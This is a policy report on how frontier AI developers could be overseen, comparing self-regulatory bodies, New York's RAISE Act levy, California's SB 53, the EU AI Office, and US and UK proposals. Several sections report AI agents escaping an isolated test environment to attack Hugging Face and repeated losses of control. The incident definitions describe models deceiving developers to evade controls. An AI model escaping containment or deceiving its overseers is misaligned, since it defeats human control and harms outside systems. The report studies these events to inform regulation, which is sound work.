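The supervisor could also ask for a rule on a given subject by a fixed date, and write its own if the self-regulator's response was inadequate. It could enforce the rules directly and punish the self-regulator for neglecting its duty. Thomas combines two existing powers. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's self-regulator to propose a standard, and the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises.

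A threat to step in only works if the supervisor has the staff to do so. Thomas would build the supervisor from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the centre's budget at $15 million and calls it too small to assess models reliably. At salaries of $1 million, that would pay for 15 engineers and nothing else, and civil service rules don't allow such salaries. Thomas's levy would fund the self-regulator, leaving the supervisor dependent on Congress for money. Giving the supervisor a fixed share of the levy would largely solve this.

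### Would rivals report each other?

Thomas argues that members will want enforcement because they want their rivals scrutinised. Each safety rule burdens some developers more than others, so whenever one developer breaks a rule, another should benefit from seeing it punished.

The obvious danger is that a dozen companies agree not to enforce the rules against each other. If six developers each have one rule that is unusually expensive for them, enforcing it might cost that developer 6 units and bring 1 unit of business to each of the other five. In each case, five developers favour enforcement and one opposes it, as Thomas expects. Over all six cases, however, each developer gains 5 units and loses 6, so they would all be better off if none of these rules were enforced.

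Such a pact would be fragile. A developer that reported all five rivals would gain 5 units in the first year, while they were still keeping quiet about its breach. If everyone then enforced all six rules every year, it would lose 1 unit a year, so its gain would last five years, which is a very long time in AI. If it could report only one rival, it would gain 1 unit and lose it again within a year, so it would be more likely to keep the pact.

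The self-regulator can therefore weaken a pact by making complaints easy. Any member or member's employee should be able to complain confidentially, and the examiners should have to respond without asking the industry governors. Antitrust authorities break up cartels in a similar way, by offering leniency to the first member that confesses.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. American audit firms gave worse reviews to competitors than to other firms, which supports Thomas. The behavior of Nasdaq dealers supports the opposite view. They kept a wide gap between their buying and selling prices for years, even though many firms took part and any of them could have won business by offering a better price.

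The two cases differ in who lost. A bad review hurt one audit firm and helped its competitors, while the wide price gaps benefited every dealer at the customers' expense. AI developers will probably behave in both ways. A developer that obeys an expensive rule has good reason to report a rival that ignores it. But if the rule is too weak, every developer saves money and the public bears the risk, so none of them has much reason to complain. Rivalry can help enforce a standard, but independent governors and the supervisor have to make sure it is high enough.

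### Capture, and the protection of incumbents

Critics see that second problem as a reason not to let the industry write rules at all. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but says those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write them. It would give the government the final say over mandatory standards. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …* and would give self-regulators only a narrow role.

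Thomas's design partly meets ARI's demand, because no rule could take effect without the supervisor's approval. But whoever writes the first draft usually shapes the final rule, especially if the supervisor has few experts. Nguyen and colleagues would use money from outside the industry to define what "safe" means, and have developers pay for shared testing tools.

They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits the Accord's auditors better than it fits a compulsory self-regulator like FINRA, because a company could switch to a more generous rating agency but a developer couldn't switch regulators.

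Incumbents might also use the rules to keep newcomers out. Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so compliance adds little to the cost of entry. He would start with developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and let the supervisor change that threshold so that members couldn't change it to suit themselves.

His reply deals with the cost of complying, but a rule can also exclude a competitor's way of doing business. A rule requiring every developer to monitor its users, for example, would prevent anyone from releasing a model for download. According to 李, some people in the industry already worry that the Standards Authority will shut developers of open models out of the discussion. The supervisor should therefore demand separate evidence that such a rule reduces risk enough to justify banning a whole category of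 products.

### Private rules and presidential control

The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Courts have since allowed private bodies to propose binding rules if a government agency approves them, and some courts also require that the agency can change them. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the law that empowered a self-regulator for horse racing because the supervising agency had too little control. Congress then gave the agency power to modify the self-regulator's rules.

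Punishment raises the same problem. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. An AI self-regulator might likewise be unable to halt a developer's business on its own authority, even in an emergency. Thomas leaves the suspension of released models mostly to the supervisor, which is legally safer but adds a step. The law could require the supervisor to keep a duty officer who can approve an emergency suspension within hours.

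Government control also means control by the president. Thomas writes that after the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He concludes that the self-regulator's board, which the president can't dismiss, is now the best protection against political interference.

The agency that he would make the supervisor has already come under political pressure. *AP sources* (PBS News, November 2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report to it informally.

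A president who can't remove the governors could still use the supervisor to reject rules, cut the budget to the legal minimum and veto new governors. Thomas suggests limiting the supervisor's edits to listed subjects, requiring it to give reasons and letting courts review disputes. These limits would help, but they are hard to reconcile with the constitutional rule, because giving the supervisor more power to override the self-regulator makes the law more likely to survive in court but also easier for a president to misuse.

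### Foreign and open-weight models

A self-regulator for American developers could leave its members competing with untested foreign models. Thomas would not admit foreign developers as members, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests. Instead, the law would bar cloud companies and other businesses from offering a foreign model in the United States until the self-regulator had certified it.

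Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different approach because their developers may have no interest in American approval. The supervisor would keep a register of approved models, tested at public expense. A business that used one would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards, and would face a penalty for lying.

These rules would reach most companies, but a determined criminal could still download the weights and declare nothing. Thomas accepts this, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. His argument is reasonable for accidents at ordinary companies but weak for deliberate attacks, since a single user may be enough to carry one out. In the long run, he favours Google's suggestion that each country test its own developers' models and recognise other countries' approvals. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that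 allies would readily accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

### Whether the industry needs seats at all

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator a levy, freedom to pay high salaries and a faster way to make rules. He says Congress has never done so, and instead creates self-regulators when it wants those features.

Congress gave the accounting oversight board a levy and salaries outside the civil service scale without letting audit firms elect any of its members. An AI overseer could therefore have most of FINRA's practical advantages without industry governors. It would lose some inside knowledge, though it could still borrow engineers for its technical committees. The president would also have more influence over it if a government agency appointed its board.

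Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the antitrust exemption in the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The government could then refuse to buy AI from companies that did not meet the agreed standards. This would give the Standards Authority a penalty it now lacks, although losing federal contracts would matter much less to a developer that sells mainly to private customers.

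## Public overseers of frontier AI created by law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws on frontier AI that apply whether or not developers consent. New York's law also requires developers to pay for the office that will oversee them, although no payment is due until the law takes effect in 2027.

### New York's levy

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The law's main duties fall on developers that train models with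 more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* requires these developers to pay the cost of administering the act "in pro rata shares". A developer that hasn't paid may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The law sets no maximum and doesn't define the shares. Thomas estimates that a good engineer earns $1 million a year. If the office hired 20 at that salary and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $3.3 million a year. If shares were based on revenue instead, the largest companies would pay most of the bill.

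A voluntary punishment fund collapses unless withholding a payment costs more than making it. It is unclear whether New York's law meets this condition. The office can demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed" from a developer that doesn't pay on time. If that amount is added to the original debt, withholding $3.3 million costs about $6.7 million. If it is only the debt itself, the developer loses little by paying late. The ban on operating is a bigger threat, but the only other fine in that section is $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

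The act entitles the office to reports from developers but gives it no express power to enter a laboratory, test a model or order an outside audit. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and, normally every three months, send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report on its risks. The office can write rules that require more reporting. Developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but a developer that used none could probably comply by saying so.

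The attorney general, not the office, sues developers that break the rules. The levy funds the office, but it is unclear whether it also funds these lawsuits, and the attorney general's lawyers have many other cases. The department's head also answers to the governor, so the levy protects the office from developers more than from politicians.

### How the other laws compare

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the same safety frameworks and model reports as New York's act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York, and they report to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly handles earthquakes and wildfires. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but New York's amended act doesn't,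 so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Illinois passed a law of the same type in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classifies all three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU's AI Act gives its overseer much stronger powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

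| | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | AI Office |
| What evidence it can demand | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments, and more by rule | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Documents, answers to questions and access to the model |
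| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who pays for the watcher | Large developers, through a levy | State taxpayers | The EU budget |

New York's levy does not fund an inspector, and the EU's AI Office can inspect developers but is not funded by a levy. A law that combined New York's funding with the AI Office's powers would create the levy-funded overseer described at the start of the report.

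The American fines are small relative to developers' revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that New York's main rules cover, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. By the deterrence condition, a $1 million fine with a 30 percent chance of detection deters only breaches worth less than $300,000 to the developer. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. At the same chance of detection, that deters breaches worth up to $450 million. A developer might risk even that fine to reach the market a month before its rivals.

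Both states can at least fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which turns many of the industry's voluntary promises into legal duties and improves on the White House Accord. However, the developer still writes the framework, and in New York it can weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break.

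The first public dispute over SB 53 was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not. An outsider will rarely be able to prove a breach when the developer writes the rule, interprets it and runs the test that decides whether it applies.

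### What developers don't have to report

New York defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and California's definition is much the same. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

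The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not fall under the 72-hour reporting deadline. Nobody reported an injury or anything near $1 billion in damage. The agents did escape their isolated environment, but lawyers could argue for years over whether they used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and how much the escape increased the danger. The deadline is of little use if it may not cover the worst known failure of the year. New York's office can fix part of this by rule, since it has the authority to require additional reports. It could start by requiring one whenever a model reaches an outside system without permission.

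Honest reporting also carries a legal risk. New York keeps incident reports out of public records, but the office must consider passing them to the attorney general. If a developer believes a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of coming to light, and the maximum fine is $1 million, hiding it costs at most $200,000 on average. If reporting it might lead to a lawsuit that costs tens of millions, the company's lawyers will be tempted to decide that the incident doesn't meet the definition. Much lower penalties for promptly reported incidents would help, as would protection for employees who report the ones a developer hides.

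### California sues OpenAI

The most important enforcement case so far rests largely on much older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

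OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't check that without the details, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide.

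OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some merit, because other developers' models have also broken into outside systems, but it is a weak defence if the facts in the complaint are right.

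The possible fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. California courts have accepted high counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on the number of misleading communications. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court to order changes in how it works, which could matter more than the fine.

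The case also shows how hard it is to collect evidence after an incident. Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Seven weeks later, according to the complaint, OpenAI had supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A subpoena applies even to companies that don't cooperate, but it gives them time to argue about every document. An inspector with a permanent legal right of access could have investigated the attack as METR did, without needing OpenAI's cooperation.

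Fifteen other states have formed a coalition to demand answers from the company about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. It is harder for a company to win over several enforcers than one, but they may duplicate each other's work, and none of these offices specialises in AI.

### How much California can verify

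*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. On this view, the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for better laws later. The American Enterprise Institute's report similarly argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

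So far California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. SB 53 gives the state documents to read but no right to test a model or visit a laboratory. According to the Carnegie report, California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed safety frameworks must be and which incident reports to prioritize. Requiring more detail would be especially useful, because the attorney general can't prove that a developer broke a promise too vague to test.

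The missing checks could matter a lot. In Gujarat, even outside auditors filed many false reports when nobody repeated their readings. California receives summaries that the developers write themselves. The developers may be more honest than the Gujarati auditors, since a false statement could lead to a lawsuit, but the state has no way to measure their honesty.

Finding people to do the checking is also a problem. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A state office can evidently attract some experts, but it recruits from the same small pool as the companies it oversees.

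### Proposals for stronger powers

Anthropic supported all three state laws, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now considers transparency insufficient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that outside testers examine every model above a certain size before release for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

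The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei's essay doesn't specify who would pay for them. Anthropic's accompanying bill would have the developer pay, but the fee should come from a levy if the evaluator is meant to be independent. Government inspection of private testers is also essential, because private regulators in the model by Bova and colleagues kept inspecting only when the government could discover what they had missed.

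Unlike a fine, blocking a release takes away what the developer hoped to gain by cheating, so the penalty grows with that gain. But cancelling the gain isn't enough to deter cheating, because a developer that skips the test would be no worse off if caught and might not be caught. In the five-developer example, cheating gains 6 units, and the penalty must be at least 10 when the chance of detection is 60 percent. A blocked release takes back the 6, so a fine or a delay must take another 4.

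A rule that applies at release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no product to block. Amodei would require strong security and prompt incident reports, but the British proposals deal more directly with the stage before release.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on developers to cooperate. They can refuse to show it a model before release or to tell it about an incident. The committee's list of gaps includes:

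- legal powers to gain access to models
- independent verification of developers' safety claims
- controls on training, containment and internal use
- mandatory incident reporting
- power to restrict or halt deployment
- protection for whistleblowers

Together these would cover most of what the American state laws leave out. The committee is less specific about funding. It says in its summary that the institute's access to talent must be "protected and strengthened", but names no levy or other source of funds there. The committee wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, with the institute supplying expertise. This division is sensible because experts can estimate the chance of a disaster but have no special authority to accept that risk for everyone else.

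Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for a single AI regulator two months earlier. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said no country had an approach that was "fit for purpose" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The government hasn't promised such a regulator. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee's chair in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

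### When the government pulls a model

The main objection to giving a government power over releases is that it might misuse that power. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how quickly the United States government acted in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary system to give the government early access to top models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

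The export controls stopped two models, which none of the laws described above has done. Losing all sales for those 19 days would cost a developer about 5 percent of a year's revenue, more than the EU's maximum fine. Anthropic presumably lost much less because it could still sell its older models. The episode shows that governments can act quickly when they skip the procedure, which undermines the claim that they are too slow to oversee AI.

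The missing procedure also makes the episode worrying. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the court review that other agencies' decisions face. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Companies can't easily prepare for a test whose rules are secret, and the public can't tell whether the government applies it equally to favoured companies and critics. If developers come to think that approval depends on politics, they will spend their effort on lobbying instead of safety.

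Amodei would limit the power to his four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Useful protections would include a published standard, written reasons and orders that expire within a couple of weeks unless a judge extends them. The same tests should apply to every developer whose model has similar abilities. These limits would slow the government a little, but an emergency order could still take effect on the first day. An independent board whose members the president couldn't dismiss would also help.

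### Expertise, speed and foreign developers

Public overseers may be able to recruit skilled staff despite limits on government pay. New York's levy can cover high salaries if the state's employment rules allow them, and the state's financial regulator has enforced cybersecurity rules since 2017. Britain's institute has become a respected centre for testing models on public money, but developers may share less with it if it could also punish them. Britain could give the power to impose penalties to another body, although the institute would still have to pass on what it found.

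Slow lawmaking is harder to fix. New York's act takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it, and Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. California's lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a trial could take far longer. The usual answer is a short law that lets an agency update the details, as New York has done for reporting. New York's quarterly summaries are also fairly quick. The office would see a new risk assessment after six weeks on average, and three months at most. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a delay of months can still be short enough to hold off a race, if the summary contains the information that matters.

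No state or country can regulate every developer. The Commons committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. But a government can regulate what companies sell inside its borders. New York's act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, and the EU's applies to foreign developers that put models on its market. Few developers would give up customers in New York or the EU to avoid a levy of a few million dollars.

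Controlling access to a market gives a government little power over a model that never enters it. A laboratory abroad can train and test a dangerous system without selling anything locally, and the system's agents can still attack computers anywhere. Regulators also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The committee lists stronger safeguards before such an "irreversible release" among its ten gaps, but a British law could do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model. Governments need agreements with each other to handle these cases, and the committee has begun taking evidence on an international convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.
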